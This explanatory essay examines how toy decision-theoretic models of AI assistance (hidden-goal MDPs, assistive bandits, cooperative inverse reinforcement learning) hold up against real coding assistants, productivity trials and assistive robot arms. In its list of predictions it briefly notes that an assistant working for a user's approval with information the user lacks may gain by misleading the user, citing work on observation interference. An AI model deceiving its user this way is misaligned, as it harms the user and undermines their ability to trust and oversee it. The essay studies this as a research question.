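# How far toy decision-theoretic models of human-AI assistance transfer to real deployments

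## What are the toy models of assistance, and what would count as transfer?

A decision-theoretic model of assistance describes mathematically how an assistant, such as a robot, a desktop program or a coding agent, helps a user without knowing exactly what the user wants. A researcher specifies what each of them can do and see, and how good each outcome would be for the user, then works out how the best possible assistant would behave. Most of these models are toys. *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein et al., 2025) describes earlier work as having around ten or fewer possible goals, on small two-dimensional boards, with tasks such as collecting lemons or gemstones. Real users with an inbox or a codebase want many more things than that, and their behavior is less regular than a simulated player's. A conclusion from a toy model transfers if it still holds for these users.

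### One kitchen, three models

Imagine a guest who offers to help a cook with dinner and does not know what the cook wants.

Suppose the cook has bought four unfamiliar spice mixes and can find out which is best only by eating them. This is a bandit problem, because the cook picks one mix each night and a night spent on a poor mix can't be spent on a better one. The guest sees which mix the cook picks but not how much the cook enjoys the meal.

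Suppose instead that the cook has chosen one of eight recipes and works as if alone. The guest watches which ingredients the cook takes from the shelf, narrows down the recipe and fetches the next ingredient. Replacing the kitchen with a board of cells and the recipe with a target cell gives a gridworld with a hidden goal.

If the cook knows that the guest is watching, the cook may take out the rice before the recipe needs it, because rice shows which dish the cook is making. What the cook does depends on how the guest will interpret it, and the guest's interpretation depends on what the cook tends to do. This is a cooperative game in which only the cook knows the payoff.

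### The formal pieces

Models of step-by-step choice usually start from the Markov decision process, or MDP. An MDP consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probability of each next state given the present state and action, and a reward for each such move. *A decision-theoretic representation of assistive interfaces* (Gori, Nioche and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a software assistant whose state records the user's last action and the number of keyboard shortcuts so far. A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state, and solving the MDP means finding the policy with the highest expected total reward. "Markov" refers to the assumption that what happens next depends only on the present state and action.

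In a partially observable MDP (POMDP), the decision maker cannot see part of the state, so it keeps a belief, which assigns a probability to each possible value of the unseen part, and updates it with every observation. *A Decision-Theoretic Model of Assistance* (Fern, Natarajan and colleagues, 2014) narrows this to the hidden-goal MDP, in which the assistant sees everything except the user's goal. Each possible goal defines an ordinary MDP, and the assistant doesn't know which one it is in. The model treats the user as part of the environment. A fixed rule gives the probability of each user action for a given state and goal, regardless of what the assistant believes.

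A multi-armed bandit has no changing state. The player repeatedly chooses among N options, called arms. Each arm pays out at random around an average that the player doesn't know and can learn about only by pulling it. Performance is usually measured by regret, the reward lost compared with always pulling the best arm. After t pulls, regret is the sum of μ* − μ(a) over the arms chosen, where μ(a) is an arm's average payout and μ* is the best arm's average. For example, if the best spice mix pleases the cook eight nights in ten and another pleases five in ten, using the second mix for ten nights gives an expected regret of three good dinners. *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* (Chan, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2019) adds an assistant. The user asks for an arm, and the assistant, which never sees the payouts, may pull a different one.

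Regret is measured against a benchmark, and researchers use different ones. Fern and colleagues compare their assistant with one that knew the user's goal. Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, in *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games*, compare the joint performance of user and assistant with that of the best pair of policies in hindsight. This is a harder standard because regret then also includes losses from the user's failure to communicate well.

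*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) models the user as a player in a game with the assistant. The model, known as CIRL or an assistance game, has a set of states S, one set of actions for the user and another for the assistant, and transition probabilities that depend on both players' actions. It also has a set Θ of possible reward parameters θ, a reward R(s, a_U, a_A; θ) that both players share, and a prior, known to both, over starting states and values of θ. A discount factor γ between 0 and 1 makes later rewards count for less. At the start, θ is drawn from the prior, and only the user sees its value. Both players then try to maximise the expected value of Σ γ^t R(s_t, a_U, a_A; θ). The parameter θ might stand for a recipe or for a trade-off between speed and neatness. For a programming task, Laidlaw and colleagues suggest a set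 of tests that the finished code should pass.

Once the user is a player, the user's own best behaviour changes. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give an example in which the user makes two items by hand, in any mix of paperclips and staples, and the assistant then makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. A paperclip is worth θ to the user and a staple 1 − θ, and the assistant starts out believing that every θ from 0 to 1 is equally likely. If only the handmade items counted, a user with θ = 0.52 should make two paperclips, worth 1.04, rather than one of each, worth 1.00. But an assistant that expects such behaviour will conclude that the user favours paperclips and make 90 of them, worth 46.8. Making one of each would signal indifference and lead the assistant to make 50 of each, worth 50, so the user would give up 0.04 on the handmade items and gain 3.2 on the assistant's.

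### Reading a goal from an action

An assistant that infers goals from behaviour needs an assumption about how a user with a given goal would act. Perfect rationality is too brittle, since a single slip by the user would rule out the true goal for good. The usual substitute is Boltzmann rationality, under which a user chooses better actions exponentially more often than worse ones:

P(a|s,g) ∝ exp(K·Q(s,a,g))

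Q(s,a,g) is the total reward the user can expect from taking action a in state s with goal g and acting well afterwards. K sets how reliably the user picks the better action. At K = 0 all actions are equally likely, and as K grows the user's chance of picking the best action approaches one. To update its belief, the assistant multiplies the old probability of each goal by P(a|s,g) for the action it has just seen, then rescales the results to sum to one.

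In the kitchen example, suppose the cook is equally likely to be making a curry or a cake, and let K = 1. A step towards the spices is worth 0 if the dish is curry and −1 if it is cake, and a step towards the flour is worth the reverse. A curry cook then steps towards the spices with probability 1/(1 + e⁻¹), or about 0.73, and a cake cook does so by mistake with probability 0.27. Seeing one step towards the spices moves the guest's belief in curry from 0.50 to about 0.73. A second such step raises the odds to e², roughly 7.4 to 1, and the belief to about 0.88. If fetching the right ingredient saves one unit of effort and fetching the wrong one adds three, help has an expected value of about −0.08 after the first step and +0.52 after the second, so the guest should wait for the second step before helping.

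Both of those beliefs depend on assumptions that the guest cannot check. If K were 2 instead of 1, a single step would have produced a belief of 0.88. The second step is new evidence only if the cook's errors on the two steps are independent. A cook who misremembers where the flour is will take both steps because of the same mistake.

When an action fits two goals, even a flawless user reveals little about which one they have. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (Lazarski and Fernández Fisac, 2026) gives a block-building example in which placing a block at the side is the only good move for one shape and one of two equally good moves for another. An assistant that starts with belief b in the first shape and sees the side move ends at 2b/(1 + b), however rational it assumes the user is. If the user wants the first shape and the assistant starts at 0.30, its belief rises only to 0.46, so it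 completes the wrong shape, and no move open to the user would have prevented this. The limit applies to an assistant that expects a literal user, who acts only to reach the goal. It disappears in this example if the assistant expects a pedagogic user, who also acts to show what the goal is.

An assumption of this kind about the user's behaviour is called a human model. The assistant's best response to a human model is the policy that earns the highest expected shared reward when the user follows that model exactly. The game then reduces to a POMDP for the assistant alone, with the user's behaviour included in the transition probabilities. The policy may not be the best one for real users, because they may behave differently from the model. Laidlaw and colleagues compared several human models with people building houses in the video game Minecraft. After three minutes, a simulated player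 trained to approximate Boltzmann rationality had finished 79% of a house, while the human subjects had finished 25%. The simulated player was also worse at predicting people's individual moves, with an error score of 12.2 compared with 1.9 for a model trained to imitate recorded play.

### The predictions

Work on these models has produced five predictions that one can check against real users.

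- An assistant that infers the user's goal from the user's actions saves the user effort.
- A user who is still learning what they like does better with an assistant that helps them explore options they would have skipped.
- Users who know that an assistant is learning from them change their behaviour to teach it.
- An assistant that is uncertain about the user's goal asks questions and defers, even to the point of letting the user switch it off.
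- When an assistant works for the user's approval and has information that the user lacks, misleading the user can pay.

The last of these is hard to reconcile with the assistance game as originally defined. Laidlaw and colleagues argue that such a game removes the incentive to deceive, because the assistant's score depends on the true θ and not on the user's opinion. But *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (2024) points out that earlier analysis assumed both parties see the whole state of the world. Users of real software seldom see all of it.

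### What would count as transfer

Numerical results, such as the share of actions that help saves, are the hardest to transfer from a toy model because they depend heavily on its layout. Every cell of Fern and colleagues' gridworld has four doors, so an assistant that opens doors at random already saves the user a quarter of the actions. An assistant that opened folders at random on a computer with hundreds of them would save far less. Qualitative patterns are more likely to transfer. For example, it may still be true in an office that help can do harm when the assistant's model of the user is wrong, even if none of the gridworld's numbers hold there.

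A design rule is an instruction to the assistant's builder, for example to make it do nothing while it is still unsure between goals that call for different help. The rule transfers if assistants that follow it serve people better than assistants that do not. The comparison should include simpler alternatives, since Fern and colleagues concede that simpler, purpose-built programs could have handled their own test tasks.

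How much a successful test proves depends on how close it came to ordinary use. There are four levels:

1. Simulated users: a program plays the user.
2. Real people on a toy task: volunteers play the gridworld or a similar game.
3. Real people on a realistic task: participants do something like their normal work, under study conditions.
4. Deployment: people use the assistant for purposes of their own.

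A test's level depends on who responds to the assistant. Fern and colleagues ran one of their tests on records of real people opening and saving files, but a program decided whether to accept each suggestion, so the test belongs at the first level.

Success at that level shows little when the simulation shares the model's assumptions. If a researcher assumes users are Boltzmann-rational, derives the best response to them and tests it on simulated Boltzmann-rational users, the test can reveal a programming error or a bad approximation but not a false belief about people, because the assistant and the test are both built on that belief. Fern and colleagues, for example, found that letting the assistant plan further ahead improved its results with simulated users, which they called unsurprising in hindsight because the planner used the same policy that drove the simulation. Chan and colleagues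 deliberately paired assistants with simulated learners they had not been trained for, and the assistance often became harmful. Their study still had no human participants, and Lawrence Chan, the first author, later wrote in *Summarizing and Reviewing My Earliest ML Research Paper* (2026) that a simple application to real human data, even in a toy setting, would have made the paper much stronger.

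Many tests of AI agents now use a large language model to play the user. This avoids the crudest circularity, but the simulated user is still a model of a human and can be wrong. *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) tested whether simulated customers could replace real ones in retail tasks, using participants in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria. Changing which language model played the customer moved the agents' success rate by up to 9 percentage points. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) found that the simulated users it examined were too cooperative and made agents look better than they were with people. The practice continues because of the cost of the alternative. *ConvApparel* (Meshi and Goldman, 2026) calls live human testing the gold standard but prohibitively expensive.

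Deployment has a different weakness as evidence, because few products came from these models. In *Post-mortem-ing My Earliest ML Research Paper, 7 Years Later* (2026), Chan recalls that assistance games never gained much traction and were too hard to apply directly to large models. By 2022 the default was to train a model of human preferences and then train a neural network to score well on it. This approach had no user acting alongside the assistant and did not explicitly model the user's uncertainty about their own preferences. Deploying such an assistant can support or contradict a pattern and show whether a design rule works, but it does not test the best response that the theory prescribes.

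## Does guessing a user's goal save effort at a computer?

Fern and colleagues first described their model in 2007 and hoped it would help office workers, among others, so computer work is a natural place to check whether inferring a user's goal saves effort. Their 2014 paper calls the model the hidden-goal MDP and brings together theorems about it and three experiments.

In the model, the user has one goal for the whole episode, taken from a list that the assistant also has, such as the folders on a computer. After each user action, the assistant may act or pass. It can base this choice on the whole history, because any earlier action may be evidence about the goal.

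### Why the best help is hard to compute

Not knowing the goal makes the assistant's problem much harder. Fern and colleagues proved that it is PSPACE-complete to decide whether some assistant policy can reach a given expected reward in a limited number of steps. This means the problem is among the hardest that a computer can solve using memory that grows only polynomially with the problem's size, however long the computation takes. Nobody knows an efficient method for solving such problems.

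The proof turns assistance into a logic puzzle about a list of clauses, such as "x₁ or not x₂ or x₃". The user secretly picks one clause as the goal. The user and the assistant then take turns setting the variables, the user by tossing a coin and the assistant by choice, and the assistant earns a point if the hidden clause comes out true. To be certain of the point, the assistant needs a strategy that makes every clause true however the coins fall. Deciding whether such a strategy exists is a standard PSPACE-complete problem. A general POMDP with no randomness in its transitions is only NP-complete, which computer scientists believe to be easier, but the user's coin tosses make this problem PSPACE-complete even though nothing else in it is random.

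Few real users are like this one. The assistant learns nothing about the hidden clause from the coin tosses until it is too late to help, whereas opening a folder called "Taxes" immediately rules out most destinations. Fern and colleagues called their hard cases "quite pathological" and looked for a narrower model in which a quick method has a guarantee.

### Help that costs nothing to refuse

The narrower model is the helper-action MDP. Each user action has a matching helper action. If the user might open the north door, for example, the assistant can open it in advance. The user earns a bonus of 1 for taking an action that the assistant has just prepared. If the assistant has prepared the wrong one, the user carries on as before, with no bonus and no penalty. The model rests on three assumptions:

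- The user is competent and, even without help, chooses only actions that are good for the goal.
- The user notices every helpful action and takes it up.
- Help never does harm, even when it is useless.

Under these assumptions, a policy that doesn't plan ahead or try to gain information works well. The assistant keeps a list of the goals that fit everything the user has done so far and prepares the action that suits the largest share of them, weighted by each goal's initial probability. Its regret is the number of offers the user refuses, since an assistant that knew the goal would never be refused.

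Suppose the user is walking towards one of eight equally likely objects. The assistant opens the door that suits the most objects, but the user opens a different one. The assistant can then rule out every object that the first door suited, because a user heading there would have walked through it. The remaining objects must all suit the door that the user chose, and they can't outnumber the ones ruled out, or the assistant would have opened that door instead. Each refusal therefore rules out at least half of the objects still possible, leaving at most four after the first refusal, two after the second and one after the third. The assistant then knows the goal, so the user refuses at most three offers, however many doors the walk passes through.

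When goals are not equally likely, a goal with starting probability p can lead to at most log₂(1/p) refusals. The average number of refusals is therefore at most the entropy of the goal distribution, H = Σ p(g) log₂(1/p(g)), which measures the assistant's initial uncertainty in bits. For eight equally likely goals, the entropy is 8 × ⅛ × 3 = 3 bits. If the user wants one object half the time and the other half is split evenly among the other seven, it falls to about 2.4 bits.

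No assistant can do very much better in general. Fern and colleagues describe a case with eight goals and three successive forks, each of which splits the remaining goals evenly. Whatever the assistant offers at a fork is wrong half the time, so the user refuses 1.5 offers on average. They did not determine how far the gap between 1.5 and 3 can be closed. In the helper-action model, finding the exact best policy is PSPACE-complete when the environment is random, but the short-sighted policy is optimal if the user has only one acceptable action in each situation.

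The guarantee also depends on the assistant's list of goals. If the assistant wrongly gives the user's actual goal a probability of one in a thousand, the limit rises from three refusals to almost ten. If the goal is missing from the list, there is no limit. Fern and colleagues expected a designer to write the list. They said it was unclear how an assistant could learn one by watching, since it can observe actions but never goals. In their experiments, they allowed for users' mistakes by starting from the Boltzmann model and, where computationally feasible, adjusting it to each user's observed habits.

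### Doors, ingredients and folders

Twelve computer science graduate students at Oregon State University played two games. In the doorman game, the program named an object, such as wood or gold, and the student walked to it from the centre of a 49-cell board, opening doors along the way. The assistant could open one door before each move. In the kitchen game, the student cooked one of eight recipes with ingredients from two shelves. The assistant could fetch, mix and heat, but it couldn't pour, because pouring is irreversible.

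The researchers tried two ways of choosing the assistant's actions in each game. The simpler one used a fixed model of the user. The other simulated how the user would finish the task after each possible piece of help, and in the doorman game it also learned from the user's earlier rounds.

| Game and method | Actions without help (calculated) | Actions with help (observed) | Average saving |
|---|---|---|---|
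| Doorman, fixed user model | 882 | 435 | 51% |
| Doorman, simulation | 750 | 339 | 55% |
| Kitchen, fixed user model | 3,175 | 1,458 | 54% |
| Kitchen, simulation | 3,188 | 1,175 | 64% |

In the doorman game, a helper that opened doors at random would have saved 25%, and one that knew the goal would have saved 78%. Even the second helper could not have saved 100%, because the user always had to open the first door. Inferring the goal closed about half of the gap between random help and perfect help.

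Fern and colleagues had no students play without an assistant. They compared the assisted students with a calculated player who makes no mistakes, which is a hard standard because students playing alone would have wasted some moves. But they counted only actions, so the table leaves out the attention needed to check which door has opened. The students also had no goals of their own to change or confuse. Even so, some always took the same path whatever the assistant did, so the assumption that users take up every helpful action was already doubtful on a board of 49 cells.

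The kitchen result is more surprising because the theorem doesn't cover it. The assistant could take several actions in a row, and the student couldn't ignore them, so wrong help could do harm. The better method acted on less certain guesses, while the other tended to wait until one recipe was much more likely than the rest and saved ten percentage points less. Waiting for certainty wastes chances to help if most mistakes are easy to undo, as they were in this kitchen, where the assistant wasn't allowed to pour.

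The third experiment came closest to office work. Bao, Herlocker and Dietterich had built a folder predictor for TaskTracer, a research project on desktop software. When a user opened or saved a file, the predictor suggested three folders and took the user straight to the first. The user needed no clicks if the first folder was right, and one click if either of the others was. Fern and colleagues made two changes. Their assistant revised its suggestions after every click, and it considered all 226 folders instead of only those the user had visited before and the folders containing them.

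On 810 recorded requests, the Windows default needed an average of 2.6 clicks. The older predictor, which had no model of the user's responses, cut that to 1.37, which was most of the saving. With both changes, the decision-theoretic version cut the average by another 10%, to 1.23, or about 112 fewer clicks over the whole data set.

The requests came from real work, but the simulated user accepted any shortcut that brought it closer to the right folder and otherwise took the best route. A real person has to read three folder names, decide whether one of them is right, and read them again when the list changes after a click. The simulation assumed that people would do this and that it would save them time, but those were the assumptions that most needed testing.

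### Suggestions that take time to read

GitHub Copilot, which became generally available in June 2022, similarly predicted the code a programmer was about to write, and the programmer could accept the suggestion or keep typing. This early form of Copilot is probably the closest of any widely used assistant to a helper-action MDP.

Its users accepted about 30% of suggestions, according to research by Dohmke and colleagues summarised in *Engineering Signals of Human-AI Collaboration in the Agentic Coding Era* (2026). This is consistent with the entropy bound, which allows 70 refusals in a hundred offers if the assistant initially gave the user's goal a probability of 2⁻⁷⁰ (about one in 10²¹) or less. A particular page of code can easily be that improbable before anyone has written it. The bound is useful when there are only eight recipes to choose from, but a limit of 70 refusals is too high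 to reassure a programmer.

Because users refuse so many suggestions, the time each refusal takes matters. Suppose that reading a suggestion takes c seconds and accepting it saves s seconds. If users accept a share p of the suggestions, the suggestions save time on average only when p × s is greater than c. At an acceptance rate of 30%, an accepted suggestion has to save more than 3.3 times as long as it takes to read one. In the helper-action model c is zero, so any offer with some chance of being right is worth making, and in the doorman game making no offer was never the better choice.

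Early Copilot seems to have saved many users effort. The best-known figure is from an experiment by Peng and colleagues, in which programmers with Copilot finished a small web server 55.8% faster. *Vibe Coding* (2026) notes that this figure is based on 95 developers and a single two-hour exercise. Cui and colleagues then ran randomised field experiments with 4,867 developers at Microsoft, Accenture and a third large company. Developers with access to the assistant completed 26% more tasks on average, but *When Digitalization Transforms Itself* (2026) points out that the results differed markedly between the companies.

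The gain went mostly to junior developers. *One Developer Is All You Need* (2026) reports little or no speed-up for senior developers who knew their codebase. Fern and colleagues' toy model gives no reason to expect this. In the model, competent users are the easiest to help because their actions reveal their goal, and even an expert has to open every door. A programmer who knows a codebase well has fewer steps left to take. A junior programmer can also learn how to do something from a suggestion, whereas the model's users already know how to reach their goals and only need to reach them faster.

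Bad suggestions caused harm. *The Rise of AI-Native Software Engineering* (2026) reviews early studies in which about 40% of the programs that assistants generated in security-sensitive situations had vulnerabilities. People with AI help also wrote less secure code while feeling more confident about it. Unlike a wrong door, which is obvious as soon as it opens, a security hole may stay hidden for years, and the user who accepts it counts the suggestion as help.

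### Experienced developers with and without AI

METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, tested whether optional help could slow people down. For *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) recruited 16 developers who had worked on large open-source projects for an average of five years. The developers listed 246 real tasks from those projects, and the researchers randomly chose whether to allow AI on each one. When AI was allowed, most developers used Cursor, a code editor with a built-in AI agent, with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet, among the best models of early 2025.

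The developers expected AI to cut their time by 24% before they started, and afterward believed it had cut it by 20%. Tasks actually took 19% longer when AI was allowed, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39% longer. Outside experts were even further off, as economists had predicted a saving of 39% and machine learning researchers 38%.

The helper-action assumptions are that users accept only help that benefits them and lose nothing by ignoring the rest, so under them the slowdown could have happened only by chance. The developers were free not to use the AI, and didn't in about one in six of the tasks where it was allowed. But they accepted fewer than 44% of its outputs, and most reported making major changes to clean up its code. They spent 9% of their time reviewing and cleaning up its outputs and another 4% waiting for them. They also couldn't tell afterwards that the AI had slowed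 them down, so it is doubtful that they could have told in advance when to refuse it.

The competence assumption, by contrast, held about as well as it ever will, but the slowdown was larger on tasks the developers knew well.

The trial provides less evidence about inferring goals, because the developers typed requests and the assistant didn't have to work out what they wanted from their keystrokes. In the doorman game, the assistant had to infer the user's goal from the user's steps. The developers' assistant still faced something like a hidden goal, though. They reported that it missed unwritten knowledge about their projects, and some of that knowledge concerns what finished work should look like.

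Becker and colleagues warn against generalising from their small sample of sixteen people. They consider their result consistent with large gains on new projects or in unfamiliar code. The disagreement with the Copilot field experiments may also come partly from what each study measured. Cui and colleagues counted completed tasks, a number that can rise if people split their work into smaller pieces. METR fixed the list of tasks first and then measured time. In METR's trial, developers with AI wrote 47% more lines of code per hour of expected work, so counting lines would have shown a gain where METR measured a slowdown.

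Researchers have not settled on a measure of effort. *A meta-analysis of the effect of generative AI on productivity and learning* (2026) found 14 productivity studies in programming. Nine measured completion time, four counted commits (saved changes to the code) and one counted lines of code. *Fragmented Markers, Mixed Results* (Wittig and Mailach, 2026) identified 187 measures across a wider literature, but a typical study used only five. Toy models avoid this problem by defining effort as the number of actions.

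### When the user has to judge the advice

People also have trouble telling good help from bad in other kinds of work. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments that measured the performance of people alone, AI alone and the two together. On average, the combination did worse than the better of the two alone. Martech Zone, a marketing site, gives the shortfall as roughly a quarter of a standard deviation (Hedges' g = 0.23). All the experiments appeared between January 2020 and June 2023, according to the abstract in The Living Library, so they tested systems that are now old.

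The meta-analysis compares the human-AI pair with the better of the two working alone, which is a stricter test than the one Fern and colleagues used. They asked whether a user does better with help than without it. Suppose a doctor alone diagnoses 70 patients in 100 correctly, an AI alone 90, and the doctor with the AI's advice 80. The advice has helped the doctor, but the pair has done worse than the AI alone. This shortfall is consistent with the prediction that assistance helps the user.

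It is harder to reconcile with the assumption that users take up every helpful action and lose nothing from the unhelpful ones. A doctor who recognised all of the AI's correct diagnoses and ignored the rest would get at least 90 right. One who gets 80 must be overruling good advice, following bad advice, or both. The comparison with the toy model is also loose because many of these experiments measured the quality of the answer, whereas in the doorman game the user always reaches the object and only the number of steps varies.

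The shortfall appeared mainly when people and AI made decisions together, and creative tasks were more promising, according to MIT Sloan (2024), the researchers' own business school. Combinations also did better on tasks where people alone outperformed the AI, possibly because someone who is better than the AI at a task is also better at judging its advice.

Pooling answers avoids that judgement. The Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* describes a study of more than 40,000 diagnoses, in which groups that mixed doctors and AI models were more accurate than either doctors or models alone, because the two made different mistakes. The experiments that Vaccaro and colleagues collected suggest that much of the information in the combined answers is lost when one person has to decide which answer to trust.

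### After coding agents arrived

METR measured the slowdown in the first half of 2025. Coding agents, which edit files, run commands and test their own work over many steps, spread among developers later that year. METR began a second trial in August, but Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026) explain in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* why they don't trust its results. Many developers no longer wanted to do half of their work without AI, and some declined to take part.

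METR (2026) reports a trial with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. Tasks took 18% less time with AI for the ten developers who had also been in the first trial (interval: 38% less to 9% more), and 4% less for the 47 newcomers (15% less to 9% more). Both intervals include zero. Between 30% and 50% of the developers said they had held back tasks that they didn't want to do without AI, and one developer finished none of the tasks for which AI was not allowed. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably discouraged others from taking part. METR thinks the true saving is larger than the estimates because the missing people and tasks are likely to be those for which AI is most useful.

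That is probably right, but the developers' enthusiasm is weak evidence for it, because developers in the first trial were also enthusiastic and misjudged the effect by about 40 percentage points. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026), a blogger's reanalysis of the same data, provides better evidence. It found that AI saved about 6% of the time overall and 12% on tasks that developers had expected it to shorten substantially. If that difference is real, developers can tell to some extent where AI will help, and holding back those tasks would have lowered the estimate. The assumption about taking up helpful actions would also be partly true of these developers.

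The toy model also makes the simplifying assumption that the user and assistant take strict turns. In the second trial, some developers worked on something else while an agent was busy, or ran several agents at once, and then couldn't say how long a task had taken. Fern and colleagues had left for future research the case of assistants that work in parallel with the user.

Newer models are better at carrying out a well-defined job. In a pilot for METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), participants had eight hours to make a model-training script run faster, using one of two Anthropic models. Those with the newer one, Fable 5, needed about 4.4 hours of their own working time to match what people with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight. Everyone had an AI model, so the pilot doesn't show how much time either model saved compared with working alone. Everyone also had the same easily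 measured goal, so the assistant had almost nothing to guess.

The gain is much harder to see in everyday work. In June 2026 a US export-control order cut off access to Fable 5 for about two and a half weeks, and developers who had been using it fell back on older models. Yining Hua of Harvard studied the interruption as a natural experiment. According to Pipeline Mag's *A Better Coding Model Didn't Get Developers More Work Merged* (2026), an AI-generated summary of Hua's paper, the rate at which developers got their changes accepted into projects barely moved, and adopting a coding agent at all had made far more difference than which model it ran on. The evidence is observational, but it fits with METR's pilot if writing code is no longer the main delay for most changes. Unlike a faster script, a change also has to suit the project and the people who review it.

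Users of current assistants still do a good deal of checking. Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026), in *Science at the Frontier*, studied how 1,819 academic scientists used ChatGPT. The scientists followed up about a third of their requests by asking for a clarification, a check or a revision, and did so more often when the request required more expertise. In the earlier calculation, this means c is still well above zero and increases with the expertise required.

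Time saved has also become a poor guide to how much an assistant is worth. METR (2026) tried to estimate the saving from 5,305 transcripts of its own staff's work with a coding agent. A language model judged how long each task would have taken an experienced engineer without AI. Across the seven people in the study, the estimated time without AI ranged from about 1.5 to 13 times the time taken with it. METR regards these figures as a soft upper limit and believes the true productivity gain is substantially lower.

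A survey shows one way such a gap can arise. When METR (2026) asked 349 technical workers about their AI use in early 2026, the median respondent reported working three times as fast but producing only 1.4 to 2 times as much value, depending on how METR phrased the question. METR's own employees, who know how far people misjudged AI's effect in 2025, gave the lowest estimates of value. METR suspects that people turn to tasks that AI has made quick. For example, a researcher might use AI to build an interactive dashboard in an hour and count a day saved, but would never have built it without AI.

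In the hidden-goal MDP this can't happen, because the user picks a goal before the assistant helps and the assistant has no influence on the choice, so every action saved is a gain for the user. When people choose their goals with the assistant in mind, the number of actions saved on a task can overstate the benefit, as with the dashboard. It can also understate the benefit if the assistant makes a valuable task feasible that the user would otherwise never have tried.

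## Do people using assistive robots want the most efficient help?

Robot arms offer a cleaner test of whether people value having an assistant save them effort, because the goal is usually an object in plain view and researchers can measure effort in seconds and joystick movements. For a person with a spinal cord injury, a robot arm may be the only way to pick up a cup without asking someone else.

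Steering such an arm with a joystick is slow. The arm's hand can move along three axes and rotate about each of them, but the joystick controls only two or three of these six motions at a time, so the user has to keep switching modes. In shared autonomy, the user steers while the assistant infers which object the user wants and adds motion towards it. This is the hidden-goal MDP again, with continuous movement instead of doors and folders.

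### Two ways to share the steering

The simpler method blends two commands. Dragan and Srinivasa, in *Assistive Teleoperation for Manipulation Tasks* (2012), do it as follows:

1. The assistant picks the likeliest target and works out a motion P towards it.
2. It computes its confidence from the distance d to that target: c = max(0, 1 − d/D), where D is a cut-off distance.
3. It converts c into a weight α between 0 and 1.
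4. The arm carries out (1 − α)U + αP, where U is the user's command.

Suppose D is 20 cm, α equals c, and the hand is 5 cm from a cup, so α is 0.75. If the user pushes forward at 4 cm a second and the assistant pushes left at the same speed, the hand moves 1 cm forward and 3 cm left each second. When the hand is more than 20 cm from the cup, the user gets no help.

That wastes some easy chances to help, because one motion may bring the hand closer to every object on the table. Javdani, Srinivasa and Bagnell (2015), in *Shared Autonomy via Hindsight Optimization*, proposed a method that helps before the goal is clear. The assistant repeats these steps as the arm moves:

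1. It updates its belief in each possible goal from the user's commands, assuming that the user is Boltzmann-rational.
2. For each goal g, it calculates Q_g(x, a, u), the total cost of making motion a from position x under the user's command u and then finishing the task in the best way for g.
3. It averages these costs, weighting each by its belief b(g): Q(b, a, u) = Σ b(g)·Q_g(x, a, u).
4. It moves in the direction that lowers the average.

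Suppose a cup and a bottle are both 30 cm ahead of the hand, with the cup 10 cm to the left and the bottle 10 cm to the right. Moving 5 cm straight ahead brings the hand about 4.7 cm closer to each. Moving 5 cm towards the cup brings it 5 cm closer to the cup but only 3.8 cm closer to the bottle, an average of 4.4 cm if both are equally likely, so the assistant goes straight ahead. If the hand is directly between the two objects, no motion brings it closer to both, and the assistant helps more as it becomes more confident about which one the person wants, much as it does in blending.

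The name "hindsight" comes from the shortcut in the second step, which assumes the goal will become known a moment later. Solving the full POMDP is intractable, but this approximation is fast enough to run while the arm moves. Because the method assumes the goal will be revealed anyway, it assigns no value to asking about it or making a test movement to find out. Javdani and colleagues consider this an advantage, since the user steers continuously and would probably find questions frustrating.

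The belief update uses only the user's commands and ignores where the arm has gone. Otherwise, each movement the assistant made towards the cup would raise its belief that the user wanted the cup, which would lead to more movement towards it.

### Faster help that users did not prefer

Dragan and Srinivasa tested blending with eight students, who moved their own arms to steer a robot called HERB towards the farther of two objects. In the timid mode, the assistant's share of control rose with its confidence but never reached 100%. In the aggressive mode, the assistant took over as soon as its confidence passed a threshold. Each student used both modes on easy and hard grasps. On half of the tasks, they made the assistant head for whichever object was nearer, so it started towards the wrong one.

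When the grasp was hard and the assistant had the right target, aggressive help was faster for every student, and they all preferred it. When the assistant had the wrong target, timid help was faster, and the students preferred that. Over all the tasks, aggressive help took 19.4 seconds longer, a large difference when the average task took about 28 seconds. But that difference depends on the study's design, which gave the assistant the wrong target half the time.

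Preferences mostly followed speed, with a correlation of 0.66, so differences in time account for a little under half of the variation in preference. The main exception was the easy grasp with the right target, where the two modes took about the same time. Some students chose timid help there even though it was slightly slower for them, saying they felt more in control.

Javdani and colleagues compared their method, hindsight optimization, with blending. Ten people with experience in robotics used two joysticks to pick up a canteen, a block and a cup, once with each method. They finished significantly faster and steered significantly less with hindsight optimization, but on average they preferred blending, with a mean of 2.9 on a scale from 1 (blending) to 7 (hindsight optimization). When asked whether they would like to use each system, they rated blending 4.9 out of 7 and hindsight optimization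 4.1.

Neither difference in liking was statistically significant, so the study doesn't establish that people prefer slower help. It does count against the researchers' expectation that people would prefer the faster method. The participants noticed the gain in speed. One got faster with practice but still disliked the feeling that the arm had "a mind of it's own".

### Control, surprise and the wrong route

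The ratings support the obvious explanation, loss of control. Javdani's participants felt more in control with blending, while their ratings of whether the robot did what they wanted differed less between the two methods. Some apparently disliked giving up control even when they agreed with the arm's motion.

Control can't matter more than everything else, though, because all eight of Dragan and Srinivasa's students gave it up when the grasp was hard and the assistant was right. Their reluctance to give it up on easy grasps may also have been caution. They said they no longer trusted the aggressive mode after seeing the robot go wrong, and that they couldn't tell from its motion whether it was right. A person who can't tell good help from bad until it is nearly finished has a practical reason to keep control.

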